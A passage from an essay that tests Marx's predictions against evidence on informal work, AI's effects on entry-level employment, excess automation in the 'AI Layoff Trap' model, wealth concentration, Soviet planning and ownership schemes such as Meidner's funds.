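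Aaron Benanav reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He thinks demand for labour is weak almost everywhere, and that this results in insecure, badly paid work rather than mass unemployment. He blames slow growth in output and investment, which he attributes to too many countries building factories for the same world markets, whereas most writers on automation blame fast technical change.

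### Informal work, poverty and Chinese wages

The closest available measure of this reserve is the number of informal workers, who have no legal or social protection in their jobs. The ILO estimated that there were about 1.7 billion of them in 2005 and 2 billion in 2024, and in January 2026 it expected 2.1 billion for that year. Their share of all workers fell over the two decades from a little over 60 per cent to about 58 per cent. A very large group of insecure workers has therefore persisted through several booms, as Marx's weaker claim requires.

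The fall in extreme poverty contradicts Marx more directly. He predicted that misery would spread as capital accumulated, but extreme poverty fell most quickly in the places where capital accumulated fastest. By the World Bank's current measure of $3 a day, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990, over two-fifths of the world's population, to 838 million in 2022, about a tenth. More than half of the reduction happened in China, and the number rose in sub-Saharan Africa. Three dollars a day is also a very low standard, and someone living on four dollars may still take any work on offer.

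China is also the best test of Lewis against Marx. In the 1990s tens of millions of villagers moved to the coastal factories, and a government report found that their monthly pay in the Pearl River delta had risen by only 68 yuan in twelve years. Employers then began to run short of young workers. Migrant workers' average monthly income rose from 1,417 yuan in 2009 to 4,615 yuan in 2022, more than doubling after inflation. Wages kept rising even though employers responded as Marx would have expected, by buying machines. In 2022 China installed over half of the world's new industrial robots.

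India fits the Marxist account better. An ILO report of 2024 found that the real earnings of regular employees fell by about 1 per cent a year between 2012 and 2022, although casual labourers' pay rose. Even though the economy was growing fast, farming's share of employment rose from about 42 per cent in 2018–19 to 46 per cent in 2022–23, partly because people who had lost city jobs in the pandemic went back to their villages and so rejoined Marx's latent reserve.

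### Technology or slow growth?

If machines were replacing workers unusually fast, output per worker should have been growing unusually fast too. American output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, when jobs were plentiful, and by about half that rate between 2007 and 2019. An industry can lose jobs even when its productivity growth slows, if its output grows more slowly still. An industry whose output grows by 5 per cent a year and whose productivity grows by 3 per cent adds about 2 per cent a year to its workforce. If output growth falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2 per cent, it sheds about 1 per cent a year.

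Automation could still be part of the problem. If robots push factory workers into cleaning and delivery, where output per worker is low, national productivity grows slowly even though some factories are automating quickly. But American manufacturing productivity also barely grew in the decade after 2010, which favours Benanav. His explanation for slow growth, an excess of factories, is less secure, because output could also have been slowed by ageing populations, cuts in public spending, and buyers who already own enough manufactured goods, as in Bessen's account.

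Robots cannot have displaced most of the world's informal workers directly, because five countries, China, Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany, installed nearly four-fifths of the new robots in 2022. But robots may also harm workers in other countries. Marius Faber found in 2020 that American robots had reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that competed with them. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* discusses the writer Ryan Avent's fear that digital technology will bring production back to rich countries and stop poor countries from catching up the way others did. That had not happened on a large scale by 2022, and Vietnam and Bangladesh had greatly expanded their factory exports in the previous decade.

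The main difficulty in the poorest countries is too little capital for a fast-growing workforce. Sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population grows by nearly 3 per cent a year, so regular jobs must grow as fast just to keep the informal share from rising. Marx would have accepted slow accumulation as a cause of the surplus of workers, but he had argued against Malthus that population growth did not cause it.

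## Artificial intelligence and employment since 2022

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots write text and computer code on request, so they can do clerical and programming work that robots did not do. Newer programs also work as agents, which carry out jobs with many steps without a person directing each step.

Agents have improved quickly. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic, another American AI company, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model had scored 41.3 per cent. Freelancers also find clients and work out what they want, so this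 score does not mean the model could take over 41 per cent of their jobs. Most of the employment records below end well before November 2026, so they show the effects of weaker AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do the occupation's tasks. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, for example, are highly exposed.

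| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | –11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

Between 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by 11 per cent in the exposed jobs and rose by 10 per cent in the others. The exposed jobs therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. The shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and the three economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

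Firms had reduced the number of young people in these jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Suppose an office has 100 young workers, and each year 30 leave and it hires 30. If 24 leave the next year but the office hires only 15, it ends up with 91. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed jobs had similarly become less likely to leave, but hiring fell by more than departures did. German factories had also hired fewer young people when they installed robots. This displacement may not show up in unemployment figures, because a graduate who takes a job in a café or stays at university does not count as unemployed.

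AI is not the only possible cause. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The table compares the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed, after allowing for other differences between them.

| Allowing for | Shortfall for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
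| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference. Controlling for education halves the gap. This could be because something other than AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, has hurt graduates' prospects. It could also be because AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

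Pandemic over-hiring explains the changes in young people's employment before November 2022 better than the decline since. Their employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and had lost that gain by November 2022. It then fell by roughly another 17 points. If firms had only been correcting their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped in 2022.

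The strongest evidence for AI's role is that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to the AI model, but not where they mostly worked on tasks with it. This comparison relies on Anthropic's classification of requests to its model Claude.

The size of the national effect is uncertain, because ADP's sample contains too many large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring at large American firms, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

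### Danish firms that use chatbots

If AI caused the decline, the decline should be greatest at firms that use AI. To test this in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

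Chatbots had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the model's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people did so to affect the average.

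Early-career employment in exposed occupations was also falling in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

The comparison does not completely rule out AI as a cause, because a firm that expects to buy AI next year may stop hiring this year and would still be counted among the firms without AI. The Danish records support the view that chatbots changed tasks before they changed jobs, but they end before AI agents could do much, so they cannot show what happened in 2025 and 2026.

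### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American think tank, and the non-profit group RAISE US compared white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing jobs.

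Only 700,000 of the 1.5 million are jobs that disappeared after April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued. A small slowdown in growth after 2019, of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, would have produced the same gap, whatever its cause. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes alongside AI.

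The evidence on entry-level work is better. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. According to Fortune (2026), RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an interest in how people judge AI. Still, the finding agrees with the payroll records.

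The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) adds that finance, information and business services had been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output kept growing. Because output rose, weak demand is unlikely to explain the whole loss. These losses have not spread into general unemployment, however. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, cites another of the institute's analyses, which found that Americans without degrees may have their best job market in years. So far the American figures show lost opportunities for one part of the workforce, but not a growing reserve army.

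### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, because chatbots can answer customers directly. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Something similar happened to American telephone operators a century earlier.

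The Philippines is an exception. Its industry association says that contact centres and firms doing other office work for foreign clients added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association counts more than call centres, so both figures can be right. Low wages may also have protected Filipino workers, as they protected Marx's stone-breakers, because a chatbot that costs less than a clerk in Ohio may not yet cost less than a clerk in Manila.

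### "The AI Layoff Trap"

If firms replace large numbers of workers, they may also lose customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms that foresee this loss still replace workers, because each firm keeps the whole saving from automation but bears only part of the lost demand.

Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and each firm pays 100 workers £30,000 a year apiece to do one task each. The proportions below come from the paper's illustration.

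1. An AI program can do a task for £9,000, so replacing a worker saves the firm £21,000.
2. The worker finds other income worth 30 per cent of the old wage and is £21,000 a year worse off.
3. Workers spend half their income on the ten firms' goods, so the firms' sales fall by £10,500 in total.
4. The loss is spread evenly across the ten firms. The firm that replaced the worker loses only £1,050 of its own sales.
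5. Handing a task over to the program also costs money. The first task costs almost nothing to hand over, and the cost rises steadily to £30,000 for the last. Each firm continues until the next task would cost more to hand over than it gains.

If s is the saving per task, ℓ the total sales lost per task, N the number of firms and k the cost of handing over the last task, then

share of tasks that competing firms automate = (s − ℓ/N)/k

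share that would give the firms the highest total profit = (s − ℓ)/k.

Here the competing firms automate 66.5 per cent of tasks, but 35 per cent would be best for all of them. The table shows the results for one firm.

| | Tasks automated | Saving | Lost sales | Cost of handing over | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms compete | 66.5 | £1,396,500 | £698,250 | £663,338 | +£34,912 |
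| All firms stop at 35 | 35 | £735,000 | £367,500 | £183,750 | +£183,750 |
| One firm stops at 35 alone | 35 | £735,000 | £665,175 | £183,750 | –£113,925 |

Every firm would earn more if all of them stopped at 35, but a firm that stopped alone would lose money. Promises to hold back would not last, because each firm gains by breaking them. More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

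Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms. In the example, a tax of £9,450 would lead competing firms to stop at 35. A tax on profits would not change their decision, because the choice that gives the most profit before the tax also gives the most after it. A basic income paid to everyone would not change it either, though it would help people who lost their jobs.

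The model combines Marx's argument about competition and machines with his argument about the spending lost when carpet-makers are dismissed. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), the writer John Ganz describes the model as Marx's idea of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics, but admits that its account of lost demand is closer to Keynes. Marx expected mechanisation to reduce profits because machines replace the labour that creates surplus value, whereas in this model it reduces profits because the workers it replaces are also customers.

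### What the trap depends on

The result depends first on what happens to the money that firms save. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods. McCulloch would have objected to this assumption, and Marx's carpet example had the same weakness.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend some of their profits this way. If owners in the example spent half, as workers do with their wages, competing firms would still automate about 64 per cent of tasks. But for each displaced worker, the owner would save £21,000 and spend £10,500 of it, replacing the £10,500 that the worker no longer spent. Sales would still fall, but only because, in the model, the money firms spend on automating tasks goes to nobody who buys the goods. In a real economy, that money would pay engineers and consultants, who also buy things. The two economists say that a single-sector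 model understates the problem, because laid-off workers buy less from every industry. Such a model also leaves out the people in other industries who gain.

The trap also depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If new jobs replaced 90 per cent of their old pay instead of 30, competing firms would automate 69.5 per cent of tasks, only slightly more than the best level, which would be 65 per cent. At 100 per cent the gap would disappear, and if the new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Past studies show that displaced workers have large and lasting losses of earnings. But the model assumes how much of the lost income new work will replace, which is the old question about compensation.

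The basic model also does not describe a slump like those Engels wrote about. Firms make as many goods as before and sell all of them, but at lower prices, so owners lose revenue while anyone who still has an income gets cheaper goods. Wages are fixed in this model. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall, firms have less reason to automate, but there is still a gap between how much they automate and how much would be best for them.

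If the trap is real, profits should fall during mass lay-offs, even though cheaper production would normally raise them. The two economists acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far to test this. They have shown that competing firms could automate more than is good for the firms themselves, but they haven't shown that firms are doing so.

If every firm in the model gave all its profits to its own workers, the firms would still automate about 64 per cent of tasks, because each firm's rivals would still bear most of the lost demand. A single owner of all ten firms, whether a monopolist or society as a whole, would automate only 35 per cent. This supports Engels's preference for common ownership over separate co-operatives. But the tax would have the same effect without a change of ownership, so in this model competition causes the excess automation, rather than private ownership.

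### If machines could do nearly all the work

Automating most work does not have to lower wages. Suppose building a house takes 100 tasks of one day each, and machines can do 99 of them. A builder who used to spend 100 days on a house can now do the one remaining task on a new house every day. If there are enough machines to do the rest, and enough buyers, builders' pay could rise many times over.

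If there are only a few machines, builders compete for the jobs working with them, and their pay falls. Robert Allen described the same problem with workers and looms in Britain before 1840. Once a machine can do all hundred tasks, no employer has to pay a builder more than the machine costs.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out when AI would raise wages and when it would lower them. They found that wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, but collapse if AI eventually reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task people can. Wages may fall before then if automation outpaces investment in the machines workers use.

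Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), reached a less gloomy conclusion about pay. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. People can still have jobs, and their pay need not be lower than today's, but their share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. If human work is worth £1 trillion a year and computers produce another £1 trillion, workers receive half the total. If computers' output then rises to £99 trillion, workers receive 1 per cent, even if nobody's pay has fallen. In Marx's terms, workers would suffer extreme relative impoverishment but no absolute impoverishment.

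A wage that falls in pounds may still buy as much as before, because machines also make goods cheaper. Suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's work for £5, and the cost of everything except land falls by three-quarters.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | £20 | £5 |
| Cost of goods the worker buys | £14 | £3.50 |
| Cost of land, paid through rent | £6 | £6 |
| Total cost of the same living standard | £20 | £9.50 |
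| Part of it that an hour's wage buys | all | 53% |

If the worker needed no land, £5 would buy what £20 did before. Land matters because machines cannot produce more of it, and scarce energy or minerals would have the same effect. This recalls Ricardo's warning about machinery, although here the landlord gains too.

The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the machines, land and energy. If many companies offer equally good AI, competition passes much of the gain on to customers, but a few companies can keep more of it if they control the technology. People who own nothing would depend on cheap goods, low wages or public support, which is why some people want the public to own a stake in AI.

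Cash payments could replace lost income without restoring workers' bargaining power. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather use the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers can demand better pay when jobs are plentiful. Kalecki thought employers opposed full employment for the same reason.

### Can there be profit without workers?

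Marx's theory of value has difficulty explaining profit in a fully automated economy. Suppose an economy grows only corn and nobody works. Each year, machines use up 80 bushels, as seed and to replace worn parts, and harvest 100. The owner gains 20 bushels, a profit of 25 per cent. On Marx's theory there should be no profit, because surplus value comes only from labour. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made this objection in 1898.

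A Marxist can explain how a single fully automated firm makes a profit. In *Capital Vol. III*, competition distributes surplus value among industries, so a firm without workers can receive some that workers elsewhere created. This explanation fails if no firm has workers.

Another reply, close to Marx's notebook passage of 1857–58, is that such an economy would no longer be capitalist. This is true by definition if capitalism means wage labour, but the owners could still keep everyone else from using the machines and trade the products among themselves. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in 1905 that capital could keep growing with only one worker left to run all the machinery.

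Marx's account of profit fails in this case, but his question about who owns the means of production becomes more important, because someone who cannot sell labour and owns no machines has no market income. His idea of a reserve army would no longer fit either, because employers keep a reserve only if they expect to need workers again.

### The disagreement on the left

Fabian Winter's *Marxism, AI and Der Spiegel’s fear of revolution* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) treats AI as confirming Marx. It is a reply to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which had put Marx on its cover that August with the headline "Marx sensed it". Winter argues that automation now threatens intellectual work on a large scale for the first time, so engineers and graduates face the same future as factory workers. He cites the *Communist Manifesto*, in which Marx and Engels said that capitalism had turned doctors,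 lawyers and scientists into wage labourers.

That passage is about professionals becoming employees, which is different from being replaced by a machine. Winter also repeats *Der Spiegel*'s figure of a 16 per cent decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs. That figure matches an earlier version of the payroll study, where it was a shortfall relative to less exposed jobs. If workers without degrees have their best job market in years, graduates and manual workers do not yet share the same troubles.

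In *AI and the Class Struggle*, Hugo Pompougnac (2026) doubts that mass automation is coming. He argues that capitalism keeps labour so cheap that people cost less than machines. Clothing firms, for example, moved to barely automated factories in Bangladesh. He thinks employers use AI mainly as a pretext for pressuring workers, and points to Optifye.ai, a company whose system films factory workers and compares their output.

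Marx made the same argument about cheap labour, and the growth of the Philippine industry is consistent with it. But the argument holds only while the machine costs more than the worker. Chinese employers bought robots in large numbers as wages rose, and office workers in rich countries are expensive. Pompougnac's argument is a good reason to expect automation to reach poor countries later, though it does little to show that automation will not reach them at all.

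He also argues that AI depends on hidden human labour. People in Kenya, Madagascar and the Philippines label data and rate models' answers, often for a few cents a task. He puts their number in the hundreds of millions and credits the World Bank, but the Bank's estimate of 154 to 435 million covers online gig workers of every kind, including designers and programmers. Marx would have placed many of the labellers and raters in the stagnant part of the reserve army. Their work shows that current AI still needs people, but not that it needs as many as it replaces.

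In *Marx on AI*, the economist Chris Dillow (2026) writes that hopes and fears about AI both miss the main point, which is that its owners decide how to use it. He sees little new in this. Cameras and barcode scanners had already helped firms watch low-paid workers more closely. He adds that people who seem to work for an algorithm really work for its owners. Because this view does not depend on how many jobs disappear, evidence on pay, monitoring and control at work could settle it, but employment figures cannot.

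Ganz and Pompougnac disagree about how far automation will go, but both see AI as the clearest case yet of social production under private ownership. Companies own the models they train on text that millions of people wrote. Ganz thinks a tax would not go far enough and wants society to coordinate investment in AI.

The usual reply, that contributors have already been paid, is weaker for AI than it was for the mill's own spinners, because AI companies never paid most of the people whose writing they used. (The reply never covered the enslaved people who grew most of the British mills' cotton before the American Civil War.) The companies can answer that copying a text does not take it away from its author, and that they paid for the computers and engineers needed to turn the text into a model. Even if the writers are owed something, it might be a fee rather than a share in the company.

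## Who has owned production since Marx

Marx expected production to pass into fewer and fewer hands until workers took it over. Since he published *Capital* in 1867, large firms have come to dominate business. Communist governments also came to rule about a third of the world's people, though seldom in countries that were already industrial.

### Large firms and the small ones that survive

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to measure how much of the country's business belonged to its largest corporations. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann) provides similar figures for ten other market economies.

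| Share of the largest firms | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate assets, top 1% of US corporations | 70% (early 1930s) | 97% (2018) |
| Corporate assets, top 0.1% of US corporations | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Manufacturing assets, 100 largest US manufacturers | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) |
| Sales, top 1% of firms in six countries | about 50% (1950s) | about 80% (2010s) |
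| Equity capital, top 1% of firms in three countries | about 40% (early 1900s) | over 70% (recent decades) |

These figures support Marx's prediction of centralisation, but they describe thousands of firms. The United States has about six million corporations, so the top 1 per cent is about 60,000 firms, compared with fewer than 5,000 in the early 1930s. Kwon and colleagues found a similar rise in concentration when they followed a fixed number of firms.

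Large firms can gain a larger share of national sales without becoming monopolies. If a supermarket chain opens a branch in each of 100 towns that had a single grocer, national concentration rises, but shoppers in every town gain a choice. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run increase in profits as a share of sales.

The largest 1 per cent of employers had about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century, even as sales became more concentrated. If the largest employers also had the largest sales, their sales per worker were the same as other firms' in the 1950s and four times as high by the 2010s. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms may have grown by automating instead of hiring, which is close to what Marx expected of merged firms. In retail and wholesale trade, where there was less to automate, employment became more concentrated too.

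Small firms have therefore survived as employers. American firms with fewer than 500 workers employ a little under half of the private workforce. About half of new firms close within five years, so Rosa Luxemburg was right that small firms can stay numerous even though few last. The survival of small firms as a group weakens Marx's account of revolt, which relied on large-scale industry to bring workers together.

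### Savers as owners

Bernstein answered Marx in 1899 by counting shareholders. The English sewing-thread trust had 12,300 of them, and the 6,000 who held its ordinary shares had invested an average of £60 each. He concluded that an industry could be concentrated in a few firms and still have thousands of owners.

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means calculated that 200 companies held nearly half the assets of American corporations outside banking. In 44 per cent of the 200, no shareholder owned enough to control the company, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. The telephone company AT&T had over half a million shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1 per cent.

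Pension funds then spread ownership further. The management writer Peter Drucker claimed in 1976 that American workers owned at least a quarter of the country's shares through their pensions, and called this "pension fund socialism". Millions more people have since invested through index funds, which buy the shares of every company in a market index. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold roughly a fifth or more of a typical large American company.

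Drucker argues that ownership has become social without a revolution, because bus drivers and teachers own the factories. A Marxist would say that the bus driver owns a claim to income but has no say in running the factories, because the fund manager usually casts the votes. Most shares also belong to a small minority. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts the holdings of the richest 1 per cent of American households at $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026) puts those of the next 9 per cent at $20.9 trillion. Together they owned nearly nine-tenths of the total. The poorest half owned 1.1 per cent in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Holdings average roughly $21 million per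 household in the top 1 per cent and $9,000 in the bottom half.

These figures leave out pension accounts, where Drucker's case is better. The richest 1 per cent hold only 11.8 per cent of the money in individual workplace pensions, according to the sum of the Federal Reserve's figures for the top 0.1 per cent and the rest of that group. But these accounts contain only about $14 trillion. Even if all of it were in shares, including it would lower the top 1 per cent's portion from about half to a little over 40 per cent. More than half of American families now own some shares, so Bernstein was right about the number of owners, but the Marxist reading is nearer the truth about how much they own and what they control.

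### The fall and rise of top wealth shares

Wealth as a whole became much less concentrated between 1914 and 1980. The table gives rounded estimates from Thomas Piketty, Anthony Atkinson and other economists.

| Share of private wealth held by the richest 1% | 1914 | About 1980 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| France | 55% | 17% | 25% |
| United States | 45% | 23% | 32–35% |

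Two world wars destroyed property, inflation wiped out the value of government bonds, and governments taxed large incomes and inheritances heavily. All this happened without workers taking over production, which counts against any claim that wealth must keep concentrating under private ownership.

Much of the gain went to middle-class families who bought houses. A house is not a means of production in Marx's sense, so a family could become much wealthier and still depend on wages. The poorest half of the population still owns very little, as it did in 1914.

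American wealth has become more concentrated since 1980, as taxes on the rich fell and share prices rose sharply. In the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1 per cent owned 31.7 per cent of it, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, according to CBS News. Britain's very different record suggests that governments and housing markets affect how concentrated wealth becomes as much as capitalism does.

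### Why revolution came to farming countries

About four-fifths of Russians were peasants when the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, and China was even more rural in 1949. Both states had broken down in war, and millions of peasants in both countries wanted the landlords' land. Russia also had some very large factories. The Putilov works in Petrograd employed about 30,000 people, and for most of its history its workers could not legally organise.

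Workers in the industrial countries had more to lose from revolution and other ways to improve their lives. Of these countries, Germany came closest to the revolution Marx expected. Workers and soldiers formed councils across the country in November 1918, but in December the councils' delegates voted by a large majority to hold parliamentary elections. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which were industrial, became communist only after the Soviet army arrived.

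In an 1882 preface to the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels wrote that a Russian revolution might succeed if it set off workers' revolutions in the West. Lenin counted on help from such revolutions but never got it. Marx's defenders can therefore fairly say that the Soviet Union was not the socialism he predicted, which was to inherit an advanced economy. But after a century and a half, there is still no example of the socialism he did predict.

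### What state ownership did in the Soviet Union

Angus Maddison estimates that Soviet output per head grew by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1928 and 1970, rising from 21 to 37 per cent of the American level. The state achieved this by investing heavily and moving peasants into factories. Its forced collectivisation of farms led to a famine in 1932–33 that killed at least five million people. After 1970, with few villagers left to move, growth slowed to about 1.3 per cent a year, and by 1989 output per head had fallen to 31 per cent of the American level.

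The Soviet Union ended open unemployment. It closed its labour exchanges in 1930, and factories were usually short of workers afterwards. Managers had to meet output targets and seldom went bankrupt, so they kept spare workers. This supports Marx's view that a reserve army is not a law of nature. It also illustrates Kalecki's point that full employment makes dismissal less of a threat. In 1940 the government turned to criminal penalties instead, making it punishable by prison to leave a job without permission. It did not repeal the law until 1956.

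Soviet workers, like Engels's Prussian railwaymen, worked for an owner they did not control. Factory committees had taken over many plants in 1917, but by the spring of 1918 Lenin was demanding obedience to a single manager. The state later banned independent unions, and in 1962 troops shot dead more than twenty people during a strike at Novocherkassk.

Yugoslavia gave elected workers' councils real powers from 1950 and let firms sell in markets. It also had high unemployment, and hundreds of thousands of its people went to work in West Germany.

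### Planning without prices

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the means of production could not run them rationally, whatever its intentions. Suppose planners have two designs for a bridge, and labour costs £10 an hour.

| | Steel | Labour | Cost with steel at £200 a tonne | Cost with steel at £300 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 tonnes | 2,000 hours | £40,000 | £50,000 |
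| Design B | 60 tonnes | 3,000 hours | £42,000 | £48,000 |

Suppose an engineer has two designs. Design A is cheaper if steel costs £200, and design B is cheaper if it costs £300. To choose between them, the engineer needs to know how valuable the steel is in other uses. In a market, buyers compete for the steel, and its price reflects that value. A state that owns all the steel never buys any, so Mises thought it would have no meaningful price to use. Counting the hours of labour in the steel would not help, he argued, because this ignores the scarcity of ore and differences in skill.

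The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 that planners could find prices by trial and error:

1. The planning board announces a price for steel, even if it is only a guess.
2. It tells managers to choose the cheapest method at the announced prices, and to expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. If steel runs short, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers it.

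In theory this leads to the same prices as a competitive market, while the profits go to the public. Lange added that real capitalism, with its monopolies, did worse than the textbook version his opponents were defending.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, thought Lange had assumed away the main difficulty. In a 1945 article he pointed out that when tin becomes scarce, thousands of buyers use less of it because the price has risen, without knowing what caused the shortage. The knowledge they act on is local, such as which machine is idle or which customer will accept a substitute. Nobody could collect all of it, and some of it does not exist until competition forces a firm to find a cheaper method. A board would also change prices slowly and set them for broad classes of goods.

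No country fully adopted Lange's scheme, so the evidence on it is only indirect. Soviet planners drew up balances for a couple of thousand major products out of many millions. Factories with targets set in tonnes had an incentive to make their goods heavy. From 1968, Hungary let its state firms respond more to prices, and its shops became better stocked, but the government kept rescuing firms that lost money. Output per worker in East Germany was between a third and a half of the West German level in 1990, though the two regions had been about equally productive before the war. War reparations and lost trade caused some of that gap, but hardly most of it.

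The record supports Hayek on whole economies. Planning did better where the goal was simple and cost mattered little, as with weapons and space rockets. It also works inside large companies, as Engels observed of trusts. The 1,000 largest American companies now take about half of all company revenue, according to Ma and colleagues, and each plans its own production. But these companies can compare their costs with outside market prices, which a planner for the whole economy could not do.

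### Between private and state ownership

After 1945 most rich countries kept private ownership and taxed it heavily. Their governments spent about a tenth of national income before the First World War and now spend between a third and a half, much of it on pensions, health and schools. A worker with unemployment benefit and free medical care still depends on wages, but can wait longer for a decent job.

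Britain also nationalised coal, railways, gas, electricity and steel between 1946 and 1951. Public ownership did not stop machines from replacing workers. Employment in the coal industry fell from about 700,000 in 1947 to under 300,000 in 1971, as the state closed pits, mechanised others and lost customers to oil. The state could spread out the closures and move some miners to other pits, which a struggling private owner might not have done.

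Sweden came closest to a gradual transfer of ownership. In 1975 the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger firms issue new shares each year, worth a fifth of their profits, to funds run by the unions. If a firm earned 10 per cent a year on its capital, the funds would receive shares worth 2 per cent of that capital each year and would own half the firm in about 35 years. Meidner wanted to capture the high profits that successful firms made because unions held back their wage claims. Opponents objected that union officials would come to control most of industry and that individual workers would own nothing they could sell.

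Tens of thousands of employers marched against the plan. The version Parliament passed in 1983 financed the funds through taxes and limited how much of any company a fund could own. A centre-right government won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, which then held only a few per cent of Swedish shares. Kalecki's view that employers resist threats to their control explains the march well, though many voters disliked the plan too.

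Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The fund buys only foreign assets, including about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and the government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return of 3 per cent a year. The fund shows that a state can own capital on a large scale without planning production. But Norway had oil to start with, and the fund leaves control of companies almost entirely to others.

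### Who owns AI

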